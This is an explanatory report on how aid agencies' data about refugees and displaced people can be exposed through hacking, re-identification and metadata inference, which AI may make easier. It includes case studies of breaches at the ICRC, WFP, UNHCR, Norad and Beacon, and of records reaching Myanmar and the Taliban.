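# Protecting humanitarian data from AI-enabled hacking, re-identification and inference

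## What data aid organizations hold and how it can be exposed

Humanitarian data is the information aid organizations collect about people affected by war, disaster and displacement. It includes names, locations, family ties, health records and, in many places, fingerprints and iris scans. Large holders include the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), the World Food Programme (WFP), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). In *“Do no harm” in the digital age*, the London charity Privacy International thought it likely that data would be collected and processed about each of the about 90 million people due to receive humanitarian aid in 2018.

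An aid recipient is anyone who receives or has applied for humanitarian aid. For some recipients, exposure of their data can lead to arrest, extortion or death. AI can increase this danger by making it easier to break into the systems that hold the data, re-identify people in records whose names have been removed, and infer from scattered pieces of data where people live, where they go and whom they meet.

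### One family's records

Take a family of five that has just crossed a border. The father's brother disappeared on the way.

Aid organizations first collect people's data at registration, for which UNHCR describes five standard data sets in *Planning and Preparing Registration and Identity Management Systems*. The smallest takes about three minutes per family to collect and covers the number of people, their ages and sexes, any special needs, the name and country of origin of one contact person and, optionally, GPS coordinates. Emergency registration takes about 15 minutes and adds everyone's full name, date of birth, marital status and relationship to the contact person, with a phone number and address if the family has them. A 25-minute registration adds religion, ethnicity, occupation and the names of each person's parents. A 50-minute registration also records details of other relatives,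 identity documents and the reasons why the family cannot or will not go home. Iris scans add four minutes, or ten if staff also take fingerprints. Staff can also record "specific needs" from a list of 71 codes, which includes child spouses and teenage pregnancies.

UNHCR wants the photographs and biometrics (bodily features that a computer can match) largely for deduplication, or checking whether a person has already registered for the same aid. In *Implementing registration within an identity management framework*, it describes the aim as identities that are unique worldwide and safe from loss, repeat registration and fraud. The longer interviews serve other purposes, such as deciding refugee status or arranging resettlement.

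This is in some tension with data minimization, the practice of collecting, sharing and keeping only the data that a stated purpose requires. Giving a family blankets requires little more than the data from the three-minute interview, while a resettlement case requires most of the data from the 50-minute one. UNHCR tells its staff to respect necessity and proportionality, but it also encourages them to work towards collecting the comprehensive set as their capacity grows. Under the ICRC's stricter biometrics policy (2019), staff should not collect data that could cause harm nobody can mitigate.

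Next the family collects food. *Not Yet Another Digital ID* (Wang, Lueks and colleagues, 2023) draws on more than a year of work with ICRC staff to describe how such programmes run. Staff at a registration desk decide what each household may have, typically after consulting village elders or others who know the community. A distribution point, often run by a third party, gives out the goods. Auditors then check the records, because donors want proof that the aid reached the right people. Most of the ICRC's systems were still on paper. One common kind is a single list of every eligible household, so anyone who obtains it can identify them all. UNHCR has moved further towards digital checks. By early 2020 it had put iris and fingerprint scanners at 100 or more food-distribution sites in 14 countries and fed the results into a tool that tracks assistance, according to Biometric Update's *UN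 biometrics program for refugees spreads through Africa and into Asia*.

If the aid comes as money, more organizations hold data about the family, and the aid organization does not control what they collect or keep. The family needs an account with a bank or a mobile-money company, which normally asks for identity documents. According to the ICRC's *Financial Service Provider Data Flow* (2024), the provider probably also has a legal duty to screen customers against sanctions lists. Each payment then creates more records. *The Humanitarian Metadata Problem* (Pirlot de Corbion, Hosein and colleagues, 2018), a study for the ICRC, lists what a phone company can store about one mobile-money transfer: both phone numbers, the date and time, the amount, the location, the shop and any agents involved. In Kenya, the operator Safaricom's terms let it keep such records for up to seven years, or longer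 if the law required.

MSF counts patient records, disease surveillance, surveys, research and human biological samples among the health data its programmes create. Clinicians keep patient records so that the next nurse knows what the last one did. In most poor settings, MSF still keeps these records on paper, according to Justine Stewart of the software supplier OpenFn, who describes a new automatic link between electronic medical records and reporting systems. The link should save hours of copying by hand, but it also removes some accidental protection, because paper files take a thief longer to search and copy.

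Last, the father asks the Red Cross to look for his brother. He would fill in the Finnish Red Cross' *Tracing request* with both men's parents, ethnic origin and occupation, the brother's last known address, exactly how they lost contact, and the names and addresses of people who might know more. The Irish Red Cross' *Tracing Request Form* (2021) also has boxes for tribe, clan, sub-clan and family lineage. The search could probably not work with much less. ICRC's *Restoring Family Links while respecting privacy* (2024) says tracing would be impossible without sending and matching personal data. But the file now describes people who never approached the Red Cross. Under the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Code of Conduct on Data Protection* (2024), tracing data can concern witnesses, neighbours and community leaders, as well as the missing man, who cannot be consulted.

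### Why this differs from a customer list

Under UNHCR's test, consent is free only if a person has a genuine choice and can refuse or withdraw without adverse consequences. A family that must register to eat cannot give free consent by that test. *Cash and Voucher Assistance* (Marelli, 2024), a chapter of a handbook on humanitarian data protection, accepts the argument that people in this position have no real choice unless the organization also offers aid some other way. Understanding is also a problem, because few people could follow where a mobile-money record goes, and using the service creates that record whatever they agreed to.

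One remedy is to offer people another way to receive aid. The ICRC tells its staff always to prepare one, such as cash in an envelope or goods in kind, and to make sure that people do not accept data sharing for fear of losing aid. Another remedy is to justify the processing by public interest instead of consent, which makes the organization responsible for judging the risk. However, the ICRC found that many national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies cannot use that basis under their domestic law, so they have to rely on consent. Asking people is still useful. The Finnish form, for example, lets an enquirer object to sharing with particular bodies, which helps someone who fears one ministry, even if it narrows the search.

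Aid organizations often work under the control of a party to a war and have to deal with the people whom recipients fear. In its notice to enquirers, the Finnish Red Cross lists defence ministries, prison authorities and non-state armed groups among those who may receive tracing data, since those who detained a person are the most likely to know where that person is. The notice also covers possible legal duties to share data for law enforcement or national security. According to the ICRC, some national societies have already received requests for personal data for purposes incompatible with their humanitarian mission. In Yemen, WFP and the Houthi authorities clashed over control of biometric data. Organizations facing such demands risk losing access to the people they serve if they refuse, and losing those people's trust if they comply.

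Finally, an iris cannot be replaced after its scan is stolen, unlike a bank card number. Marelli, in *Biometrics*, adds that some scanners can read irises from a distance, and that a scan may one day reveal more than anyone foresaw when taking it, such as ethnic origin or health conditions. In favour of biometrics, he notes that they are hard to counterfeit and can establish the identity of displaced people who have no papers. *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (2025) uses iris scans in refugee camps as a worked example, and suggests that a simple code may be enough for food distribution, with less risk. Family ties are as permanent as irises, and a leaked record of a family tie exposes two people.

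### Who might want it

A threat model states who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. Wang and colleagues wrote one for aid distribution in which the possible attackers depend on what is being protected. To prevent fraud, they treat recipients as possible attackers and trust the staff who handle registration and distribution, since a dishonest registration clerk could enrol friends anyway. To protect registration details, they trust the registration staff, who need to know them, but treat the distribution point, the auditors and other recipients as hostile. For the log of who collected what and when, they trust only the recipient.

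Pirlot de Corbion and colleagues list police, domestic and foreign intelligence services, border agencies, companies and people traffickers among those outside the programme who may seek the data. How each could use it depends largely on what the files contain.

An intelligence service could use the data to identify members of an ethnic group it regards as suspect, or to map a family's contacts. If the family fled the state that the service works for, it would also be interested in why they left and in the relatives who stayed behind, whom it can still reach. Armed forces could use coordinates and group sizes to find where a community is sheltering, and ages and sexes to find men of fighting age. An armed group might look for recruits, a deserter's parents, or people who took aid from the opposing side.

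Criminals need less data to do harm. A trafficker could search for households headed by children. An extortionist with the tracing file could telephone the father and claim to hold his brother, citing the correct clan and last address as proof. Local officials may want only the distribution list, so they can remove rivals or learn whom to ask for a share of the food. Lenders can also harm aid recipients, though less severely. In one scenario from Pirlot de Corbion and colleagues, a loan app finds aid notifications among a person's text messages, and a machine-learning model lowers that person's credit score.

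### Four routes of exposure

Intrusion is unauthorized access to a computer system that holds data. In 2022, attackers broke into servers holding the data of more than 500,000 people in the Red Cross tracing network. AI can make intrusion cheaper by doing much of the work that once took skilled people to find weak points and write deceptive messages to staff.

Data can be exposed without hacking when a soldier takes a paper list, an organization leaves a country in a hurry, or a bank obeys a court order. If a recipient's name matches a sanctions list, even falsely, a bank may have to report that person to security agencies. The ICRC notes that in some places released detainees and their families face a higher risk from this screening than other civilians. It says it can do very little once the law requires disclosure. It therefore wants staff to study a bank's obligations before signing an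 agreement, and to demand advance notice of any disclosure so that the ICRC can invoke its legal immunities. AI makes captured archives easier to use by reading, translating and matching the names in them. Until recently, anyone who stole a long handwritten list in a foreign language struggled to find a name in it, as aid workers themselves do.

Re-identification means linking a record without a name to the person it describes. The usual target is microdata, a dataset with one row for each person or household, such as the results of a needs survey in a camp. Deleting the names leaves quasi-identifiers, which are details such as age, sex or place of origin that can identify a person in combination. A camp may have many widows and many people from a given village, but perhaps only one 34-year-old widow from that village with five children. AI can reduce the work of re-identification by comparing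 such details across many sources, including free text that an analyst would otherwise have to read.

The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement concedes that new technology makes it difficult to ensure that nobody uses anonymous information to identify people. Yet it oddly concludes that its rules should not cover such information. For cash aid, Marelli suggests a partial safeguard of sending the bank only a code and an amount. He cautions that banks' rigid systems may not allow this, and that someone with other data to compare could still identify the person behind the code.

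Inference from traces starts with metadata, which is data about a message or transaction, such as its time, place and parties, not its content. Pirlot de Corbion and colleagues compare it to what a postman can learn without opening a parcel. The label gives the sender and the address, the wrapping suggests a present, and a parcel every week suggests a relationship. According to the ICRC's *Digital trails could endanger people receiving humanitarian aid*, an outsider could infer sleep patterns, travel routines and frequent contacts from the metadata of phone messages. Working out a person's home, routine, contacts and movements from such data is called pattern-of-life inference. With AI, far fewer analysts can search millions of these records for patterns.

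Pirlot de Corbion and colleagues give a hypothetical case that combines this route with handover. An aid organization sends cash by mobile phone to a semi-nomadic group after bad weather. Two years later, a new regime turns on the group. Its police use the financial authorities' access to phone-company records to identify everyone who received the money, then use the phone numbers to locate them. The police don't need to hack anything, and they could do this even if the aid organization had deleted its own files long before. To protect the recipients, the organization would have had to act at the start, by negotiating a shorter retention period, including other groups in the programme, or delivering the money differently.

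### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on these routes, and each covers only part of the way from a record to a harm.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Breach reports | That someone got in, and how many records they could reach | They often come from the organization that lost the data, which may never learn where it went |
| Evidence of harm | That a hostile party held or used the data | Captors rarely reveal how they found someone, and may have had other sources |
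| Investigated attacks | How real attackers have used AI | Investigators see only the attacks they detect, and choose what to publish |
| Controlled tests | What an AI system can do against a known target | A test network may be easier, or simply different, from a real one with people defending it |
| Re-identification experiments | How many people an attacker could single out | The result depends on what the experimenter lets the attacker know beforehand |
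| Mobility studies | How much a few places and times give away | Patterns from ordinary phone users may not hold in a camp where families share a phone |
| Prototype systems | That aid can run on less data | Proofs hold only under their assumptions, and a laboratory is not a food queue |
| Surveys and audits | What organizations do to protect data | Surveys rely on self-assessment, and auditors may check policies more closely than practice |

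## Case reports: breaches at the Red Cross, the World Food Programme and the UN refugee agency

The ICRC, WFP and UNHCR have each disclosed an intrusion that exposed data on more than 500,000 people or households. The ICRC detected its intrusion in January 2022 and has explained in some detail how the attackers got in. WFP and UNHCR disclosed theirs in 2026 and have explained much less, so much of the public record on the WFP case comes from journalists and campaigners.

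### The ICRC's family-tracing servers

The attackers reached the servers behind Restoring Family Links, a programme families use to search for missing relatives. The ICRC manages the system, and national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies enter their cases into it. Sharing these records helps with tracing because a missing person may be in a different country from the relatives looking for them. But it also meant that one intrusion exposed files from at least 60 national societies, according to the ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022).

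ICRC (2022) later said that the attackers entered through a known flaw in software that checks users' logins. Computer Weekly identified the software as ADSelfService Plus, from Zoho ManageEngine. A patch, an update that closes the flaw, was already available, and the US cybersecurity agency had issued an alert about the flaw in September 2021 (The Soufan Center, 2022). The ICRC had not installed the patch when the attackers got in on 9 November, at least 40 days after the alert.

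The flaw was critical, affected a login system and was the subject of a government alert, so the ICRC should probably have patched it ahead of others. The delay is still understandable, given that the ICRC says it installs tens of thousands of patches a year.

Once inside, the attackers posed as legitimate users or administrators. The ICRC had encrypted the data, but this did not stop them, because a working system has to decrypt files for users it recognises as authorised.

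The attackers also tried to stay hidden. Some of their code was specific to the ICRC's servers and referred to their MAC address, an identifier for a machine's network hardware. Anti-malware software works largely by comparing files with known malicious ones, and nobody else would have seen these files before. The ICRC's software blocked some of the attackers' files but missed most of them. In the open letter *ICRC cyber-attack*, Mardini, the organization's director-general, wrote that the ICRC believed the attackers had tailored the code to evade both detection and later investigation.

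Endpoint detection and response software runs on each computer or server (the "endpoint") and monitors behaviour, such as which programs start, which files they open and which other machines they contact. It can flag an administrator's account that suddenly copies thousands of files, even if no file on the machine matches a known threat. The ICRC installed this software as part of a security programme it launched in February 2021. A security company working for the ICRC then noticed an anomaly on the tracing servers. The ICRC investigated and concluded on 18 January 2022 that intruders had had access to the data. None of its older defences had raised an alert, so if the ICRC had installed the new software a few months later, the intrusion would probably have lasted that much longer.

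By then they had been inside for 70 days. Alberta OIPC's *P2022-ND-083* (2022), a notice from the privacy commissioner of the Canadian province of Alberta, reports that the ICRC had told an organization taking part in the programme that the incident began on 2 November, which would make it 77 days. The ICRC presumably corrected the date as its analysis went on. The ICRC compares the 70 days with an average of 212 days to identify a breach, a figure from an IBM report for 2021. Its detection was quicker than that average, but 70 days is far longer than anyone needs to copy half a million records.

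The ICRC calls the attack highly sophisticated, which seems right for what the attackers did once they were inside, since they had tools that are not publicly available. But they got in through an ordinary software vulnerability. Prompt patching would have fixed it, although attackers with these resources might well have looked for another way in.

The exposed data included the names, locations and contact details of more than 515,000 people, among them missing people and their families, detainees, and others whom the Movement had helped after wars, disasters or migration. According to the ICRC's *Cyber security incident* (2022), people had supplied the data to open tracing requests, exchange Red Cross messages with relatives or use Trace the Face, a service for looking for relatives through photographs. The ICRC has not published a full list of fields, but a tracing request can ask for parents'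 names, ethnic origin and clan, so the files may well have held more than contact details. The ICRC also declined to say which countries the people came from, saying this would not be in their interest. It presumes that the attackers copied the data. They deleted nothing, which later made it possible to restart the service.

The ICRC announced the breach on 19 January, the day after it confirmed the intrusion, and told at least one participating organization the same day. Because it moved quickly, it made a small error in the first announcement, which said that the attackers had targeted an outside company that stored the data. The ICRC later corrected this to its own servers. The French Red Cross' *Cyber security incident and data breach affecting data hosted by ICRC servers* (2022), a notice dated 28 January, still placed the breach at a data-centre provider.

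Reaching the people in the files took far longer. Staff telephoned, wrote letters, opened hotlines and in some cases travelled to remote communities to tell people in person. Migrants were especially hard to find. The ICRC and the national societies assessed the risks of each case before making contact, presumably because a letter about a detained relative can endanger someone if the wrong person opens it. The Austrian Red Cross' *ICRC Cyber security incident* used drawings to explain what a server, data and hackers are. The work was still going on in late June 2022, five months after the discovery.

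The ICRC advised people to delete suspicious messages that claimed to come from the Red Cross, and reminded them that it never charges for its services. It also offered to discuss withdrawing their data. Most of the people it had informed by June wanted the search for their relatives to continue.

Meanwhile, the ICRC had taken the servers offline. Before the attack, the network was reuniting an average of 12 missing people with their families every day. Mardini said staff kept a minimal service going with simple spreadsheets. The ICRC relaunched the systems only after outside testers had tried to break in, and it added better threat detection and two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Some tools were still not at full capacity in June. The attackers did not reach the ICRC's other servers because it had separated its systems from each other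 before the attack.

The ICRC does not know who the attackers were or what they wanted, and it refuses to speculate. The attackers never asked for a ransom and, as far as the ICRC knew in June 2022, nobody had published or traded the data. The ICRC says the tools they used are used mainly by "advanced persistent threat" groups, which are typically run or backed by a state. The tools and the lack of a ransom demand make espionage more plausible than ordinary crime. However, they don't identify a state, and a criminal who lost access before finishing the attack might have left similar evidence.

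### WFP's registration app in Gaza

WFP's Self-Registration Application let displaced Palestinians sign up for food and cash assistance by phone. In April 2026, a month before the breach, WFP reported that more than two million people had registered remotely through its self-registration platform, and that the cost of registering a household had fallen from $12 to $0.50. People in Gaza no longer had to make expensive journeys and stand in long queues to register. WFP also listed "cloned registration pages" among the problems with its existing web platform. These fake pages can collect applicants' details without anyone breaking into WFP's systems, so WFP knew about at least one threat to this data before the attack.

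On 14 May 2026 attackers accessed the app's data. WFP has not said how, according to Antoniuk's *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients*.

However, an "independent expert" allegedly warned WFP about vulnerabilities two days before the breach. Access Now's *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (2026), a joint statement by the digital-rights group and other organizations and academics, repeats this allegation from the news outlet The New Humanitarian. Staff reportedly passed the warning to headquarters on the day of the breach and were told that the problem had been resolved. 7amleh's *The World Food Programme Must Ensure the Protection of the Palestinian Data* (2026), from a Palestinian digital-rights group, says instead that WFP's own staff had flagged the flaw. Both versions could be true if the expert told staff and the staff told headquarters.

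Neither group cites a response from WFP, and both are repeating what others reported. If the allegation is true, WFP had two days to react, while the ICRC had weeks. That is very little time to repair and test an app that two million people rely on. It may have been enough to switch the app off, though that would have stopped new registrations during a food crisis.

The same reporting suggests that WFP noticed the intrusion after one or two days, far sooner than the ICRC noticed its own. But one day may be enough for an attacker who can already query a central database.

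What the app asked for and what WFP has confirmed as exposed are different things. According to Access Now, applicants had to give:

- their name, ID number, date of birth, phone number and marital status
- the names and ID numbers of family members
- health status, such as pregnancies or disabilities
- where they were living or sheltering
- how many times they had been displaced since 7 October 2023, and the date of their latest move

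WFP urged people to update their details every time they moved or their household changed. If it kept the old entries, the database would contain a rough movement history of much of Gaza's population. Even without them, someone could partly infer where a family had been by comparing the number of moves and the date of the last one with the public dates of evacuations and offensives.

WFP confirmed a shorter list. It told recipients that the attackers had accessed names, ID numbers, phone numbers and location details, but did not list health, marital status or displacement history. Antoniuk reports that the location details included the neighbourhood given at registration. 7amleh asked WFP to clarify what "location data" covered. The answer matters because GPS coordinates can lead to a single tent, while a neighbourhood only narrows a search to thousands of people.

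A WFP spokesperson said the breach affected about 600,000 households. WFP has not said how many people that includes, but Access Now thinks it is likely to be millions. Two million people had registered, or just over three for each affected household, so the breach may have reached nearly all of them.

WFP told recipients through the messaging service Telegram on 31 May, 17 days after the breach. 7amleh compares this delay with a 72-hour benchmark. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the 72-hour deadline in EU data-protection law is for telling the regulator, while organizations must tell people at high risk "without undue delay". But 17 days is hard to defend by that standard too. During those days, a family had no reason to suspect a caller who knew their ID number and neighbourhood.

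WFP's spokesperson said that it had taken "immediate action to shut down the platform", but WFP told recipients on 2 June, 19 days after the breach, that it had temporarily disabled the app to strengthen its security. It may have closed the app twice, or closed it once and announced this late. Access Now and its co-signatories wanted the app to stay off until WFP had assessed the risks. Loy (2026) reported in *WFP restarts Gaza aid registration app, but cyber-attack questions linger* that the app was running again by 29 July.

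WFP said it was unaware of any misuse of the data. Access Now doubts that this means much, since WFP had allegedly not carried out a risk assessment by 31 May. More basically, WFP cannot see what the attackers do with their copy, so it would probably not know about misuse unless someone published it or a victim could trace a harm back to the data.

Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. 7amleh notes that since 2025 Israel has demanded personal data from aid organizations as a condition of working in Gaza, and that MSF and Oxfam refused. The demand shows that a party to the war values such data, but it is not evidence of who broke in.

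### UNHCR's health information system

On 4 December 2026, UNHCR announced a breach of its Integrated Refugee Health Information System, a web-based platform for collecting and analysing data on refugees' health and nutrition. Greig (2026) reported in *UN Refugee Agency says 660,000 impacted by data breach* that the attackers exploited a vulnerability. UNHCR has not said which one or when the attack took place, so we cannot tell how long the intruders went unnoticed.

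The breach exposed data on 660,000 people in Bangladesh and ten African countries: Kenya, Tanzania, Rwanda, Burundi, Ethiopia, South Sudan, Cameroon, Burkina Faso, the Republic of the Congo and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A spokesperson said the data included names, email addresses, employment and other personal details. For about 140,000 people, it also included information about their health and the care they had received. UNHCR says that "many" of those affected are refugees. The others may be local patients or health workers, which would help to explain the email addresses and employment details.

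UNHCR uses the platform to monitor public health and plan its response to crises. Counts of cases per camp, without names, would serve much of that purpose. A clinic does need individual records to follow a patient from one visit to the next, but UNHCR has not given enough detail about the platform to show whether those records have to be in the same system as the statistics for 11 countries.

UNHCR had only just begun notifying people in early December. It set up a website and said that it would inform and support those affected. It also directed anyone worried about their data to its local help pages (Cluley, 2026, *UN refugee agency pleads with hackers not to release health data*). Those pages will do little to help a patient in a camp who has no internet connection, so UNHCR will probably need to call and visit people, as the Red Cross did for months.

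After the attack, UNHCR took the platform offline, fixed the flaw and started an investigation. It also appealed to the attackers not to share the data or use it in ways that could cause more harm. Cluley doubts that people who target a refugee health database will be moved by this. The ICRC made a similar appeal in 2022 and knew of no leak five months later, but there is no way to know whether the appeal made a difference.

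UNHCR does not know who carried out the attack or why, and no group has claimed responsibility. The disclosure is recent, so more details may emerge.

### Breaches at a donor and a supplier

Donor governments and data storage companies also hold data about aid work. Two breaches in the second half of 2026 exposed data held by such organisations.

Norad, Norway's development aid agency, discovered on 30 October that intruders had used 27 compromised accounts to log in to its grants portal. Organizations use the portal to apply for funding from Norad and the foreign ministry. The intruders may have taken the names and email addresses of all 20,614 registered users, who represent 12,511 organizations, according to *Cyberattack on Norway’s aid agency may have swept up all user data* (Markovic, 2026). They also stole applications and supporting documents from three organizations outside Norway.

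Norad could not rule out that the intruders saw the names of applicants working in conflict zones and authoritarian states. Proof that it asked a foreign government for money can endanger a local human-rights group, and a donor's portal can expose the group even if it has protected its own computers well. Norad closed the portal, contacted the owners of the 27 accounts four days after the discovery, and reported the attack to the police, the data-protection authority and the national security authority.

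The company Beacon stores supporter and contact records for about 1,500 British charities. On 4 August it disclosed that someone had entered its systems with a compromised access key, a credential that can give software direct access to data. It told the charities to assume that the intruder had downloaded everything they kept there, including attachments. Beacon had encrypted the data, but Coker (2026) reports in *Healthcare and Victim Support Charities Affected by Beacon Cyber Incident* that the company thought the intruder might have been able to decrypt it.

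Most of the known data consists of supporters' names, email addresses, phone numbers and donations, and Beacon's customers mostly worked outside war zones, so the case is more informative about suppliers than about aid recipients. One customer was Victim Support, which helps victims of crime, and even a contact list can be sensitive for a charity of that kind. Beacon notified the charities and left each to work out whom it had to tell, which will be hard for a charity that does not know what it uploaded over the years.

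### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Way in | Time to detection | Data exposed | Notification | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2021–22 | Known flaw that the ICRC had not patched | 70 days | More than 515,000 people in the tracing programme | Public notice one day after confirmation; individual contact still under way after five months | Unknown; tools typical of state-backed groups |
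| WFP, 2026 | Undisclosed; allegedly a flaw WFP had heard about | Reportedly one or two days | About 600,000 households in Gaza | Telegram message 17 days after the breach | Unknown |
| UNHCR, 2026 | Undisclosed flaw, since fixed | Undisclosed | 660,000 people, 140,000 of them with health data | Public statement on 4 December; delay unknown | Unknown |
| Norad, 2026 | 27 compromised accounts | Undisclosed | Possibly all 20,614 portal users; applications from three organizations | Account owners contacted four days after discovery | Unknown |
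| Beacon, 2026 | Compromised access key | Undisclosed | Probably all data stored by about 1,500 charities | Beacon told the charities, which had to tell individuals | Unknown |

The totals are not directly comparable, because WFP counts households and Norad counts users who may be affected.

In the three cases where the way in was disclosed, the attackers used a flaw that already had a patch in one, working logins in another and a working access key in the third. None of the three required a previously unknown flaw. Two-factor authentication makes a stolen password much less useful, but it does less for an access key, because software normally uses the key without a person there to confirm it. An organization has to limit what each key can open and replace keys regularly.

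Encryption failed to protect data at the ICRC and perhaps at Beacon. It is still worth having, since it protects the data on a stolen disk or in an intercepted file. But it gives little protection against an intruder with administrator rights, unless the organization running the system cannot decrypt the data either.

Because the ICRC kept its systems separate, the attackers got the tracing data but, by the ICRC's account, nothing on its other servers. Keeping fewer records on the breached servers would also have limited what they could take. Each attacker had to succeed only once because all three humanitarian systems held data on hundreds of thousands of people or households in one place.

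### Whether the attackers used AI

ICRC, Antoniuk, Greig, Cluley, Markovic and Coker do not mention the attackers using AI. This is unsurprising for the ICRC breach, since no AI system in 2021 could have run such an attack. Skilled people must have done nearly all of the work.

The silence about AI in the four breaches of 2026 is weak evidence of whether the attackers used it. WFP and UNHCR have not described how the attackers got in. Even a full investigation might not settle the question, because a server log can list commands without showing whether a person or a model wrote them. Other victims have blamed AI. Three days before Greig's report, the same news site, The Record, reported that the delivery company DoorDash had blamed AI tools for a theft of its users' data.

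The ICRC case suggests how AI could change such attacks. The ICRC treated code written solely for its servers as a sign of rare skill and large resources. If AI lets less skilled attackers write such code, custom code will no longer point towards a state, and anti-malware software that looks for familiar files will miss more intrusions. Taking more than 40 days to install a critical patch also becomes riskier if AI helps attackers exploit newly published flaws sooner.

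### Breaches that stay hidden

All five organizations discovered their breach and told someone. Breaches that nobody notices don't get reported, and some of the known ones nearly stayed hidden. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) says it learned from a threat-intelligence notice that an extortion group had stolen some of its personnel and procurement data. Extortionists have a reason to advertise what they have taken, while spies have a reason to keep quiet, so state espionage is probably underrepresented among the known cases.

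An organization that suspects an intrusion may not know what it has lost. In April 2026 the Norwegian Refugee Council (2026) announced a potential security problem but could not confirm at the time that it had affected any systems or data. In 2023 the council had confirmed an attack on a stand-alone online application for one programme in one country (Norwegian Refugee Council, 2023). Such small systems are probably common in aid work, and they are less likely to have the kind of monitoring that exposed the ICRC's intruders.

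Some organizations find a breach and do not disclose it. TechRadar's *UN 'covered up' serious data breach affecting thousands of workers* described an earlier attack on dozens of UN servers in three European offices, which may have affected up to 4,000 employees. The UN told staff to change their passwords but did not tell them why. The attack became public when someone leaked a confidential document to The New Humanitarian. The UN had no duty to notify the employees because it has diplomatic immunity. Norad reported its breach to Norway's data-protection authority, and Beacon's customers were told to report theirs to the British regulator. An outsider is therefore more likely to hear about a breach at a national charity than about an equally serious one at a UN agency.

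For these reasons, nobody can use case reports to calculate how often attackers get into aid organizations' systems. WFP, Beacon, Norad and UNHCR all disclosed breaches within about six months in 2026. This could reflect more attacks, better detection or greater openness. Telling these apart would require a count of all attempted and successful intrusions.

The other large gap is the identity of the attackers. Norway's national security authority came closest to identifying them when it confirmed that the Norad attack shared characteristics with other recent ones, but Norad's statement did not specify which. An organization can hardly tell people what to guard against without knowing who has their data. The ICRC's advice to delete suspicious messages helps if a fraudster has the tracing files, but does little against a security service that has them and already knows where the family lives.

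## Evidence of harm after data reached a hostile party

The ICRC, WFP and UNHCR do not know who took their data, so their breaches are poor evidence of what happens to people afterwards. Two other cases are more informative because the data went to a government or armed group that the people it described had fled or fought. Myanmar received records of Rohingya refugees, and the Taliban took over the Afghan state's databases. The most evidence on outcomes comes from a British leak of Afghans' relocation applications, although nobody has shown that the Taliban obtained the file.

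### Rohingya records sent to Myanmar

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Myanmar, which effectively denies them citizenship. More than 800,000 have fled to Bangladesh since 2016. In 2018, UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government began jointly registering them. Staff recorded each family's place of origin and relatives overseas, and took photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. In return, refugees got a "Smart Card", which they needed for food and health care.

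Bangladesh also wanted the data so that it could send refugees back to Myanmar. The two countries had agreed to this in 2017, and Myanmar insisted on first checking who had lived there. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric data, between 2018 and 2021. Myanmar cleared about 42,000 people for return. UNHCR said it had no part in drawing up the lists, but confirmed that those from 2019 onwards used data from the joint registration, including thumbprint images.

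Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees between September 2020 and March 2021, along with 20 aid workers, activists, journalists and others who had seen or taken part in the registration. All but one of the refugees said that, when they registered, staff had told them about the card and aid but not about sharing data with Myanmar. The other refugee said staff had asked for his consent, but he thought he would not get the card if he refused. Another man said nobody had asked him, but the box for consent to the sharing was already ticked "yes" on his printed receipt. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read.

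UNHCR disputes this. In its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021), the agency says staff asked separately about sharing data with Myanmar, counselled people in their own languages and confirmed each family's consent at least twice. It says those who refused got the same aid as everyone else. However, UNHCR conceded to Human Rights Watch that a more thorough explanation might have helped some refugees.

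The 24 refugees were not a representative sample. Myanmar had cleared 21 of them for return, compared with about 5% of the people on the lists, so Human Rights Watch probably sought such people out. They were also recalling an interview from about two years earlier, and had made a frightening discovery since. But the receipt is harder to dismiss, and UNHCR staff had said publicly in 2018 that the registration was not linked to repatriation. UNHCR could help settle the matter by publishing the number of refusals. It told Human Rights Watch only that the vast majority had agreed.

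All 21 people whom Myanmar had cleared went into hiding in other camps because they feared being forced back. One said that Bangladeshi security forces had threatened to bulldoze his family's hut. An aid worker saw camp leaders try, and fail, to force people onto buses in November 2018. By June 2021, Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to return, and UNHCR said that its staff in both countries had found no harm from the data sharing. Abandoning a shelter and hiding is surely a harm, so UNHCR either did not know about these cases or did not count them. However, only 12 of the 21 were on lists from 2019, which used UNHCR's data. The other nine may have been on earlier lists that Bangladesh compiled from its own registration.

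More serious harm could come later, since Myanmar still has the records. One refugee found his name on a Myanmar list of suspected members of a Rohingya armed group. He feared that Myanmar had cleared him for return so it could arrest him.

UNHCR's best argument for the exercise is that most Rohingya lack documents showing where they come from, so a record of their former homes supports their right to return. But UNHCR could have made that record in 2018 and withheld it from Myanmar until returns were safe. Its own guidelines say it should not share information on individual cases with the country of origin.

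### The databases the Taliban inherited

When the Taliban took power in August 2021, Afghan military units burned documents and tried to destroy computers. This did little good because the interior and defence ministries held payroll, pension and service records centrally. The Taliban obtained those, along with financial records from the bank that paid the troops and medical records from the military hospitals. These details come from *The Independent Policy Review* (Rimmer, 2025), which the British government commissioned to assess its own leak.

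The most direct evidence that captured records contributed to killings is a Human Rights Watch report of November 2021, which Rimmer cites. It found that the Taliban had used the former government's employment records to identify security personnel for arrest and execution, and had also obtained intelligence files on employees and possible informants. From 67 interviews, it documented the execution or disappearance of more than 100 former members of the security forces in four provinces in about eleven weeks. Rimmer does not say how many of them the Taliban found through records.

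There is less evidence about biometrics. Rimmer says the former government's biometric records are "all believed to have transferred" to the Taliban. The interior ministry had used one database to check applicants for government jobs, passports, identity cards, driving licences and the college entrance exam. The payroll system for the army and police had about half a million records, each with at least 40 fields. These included details of the person's family and tribal elders, and the number that linked the person to a biometric profile.

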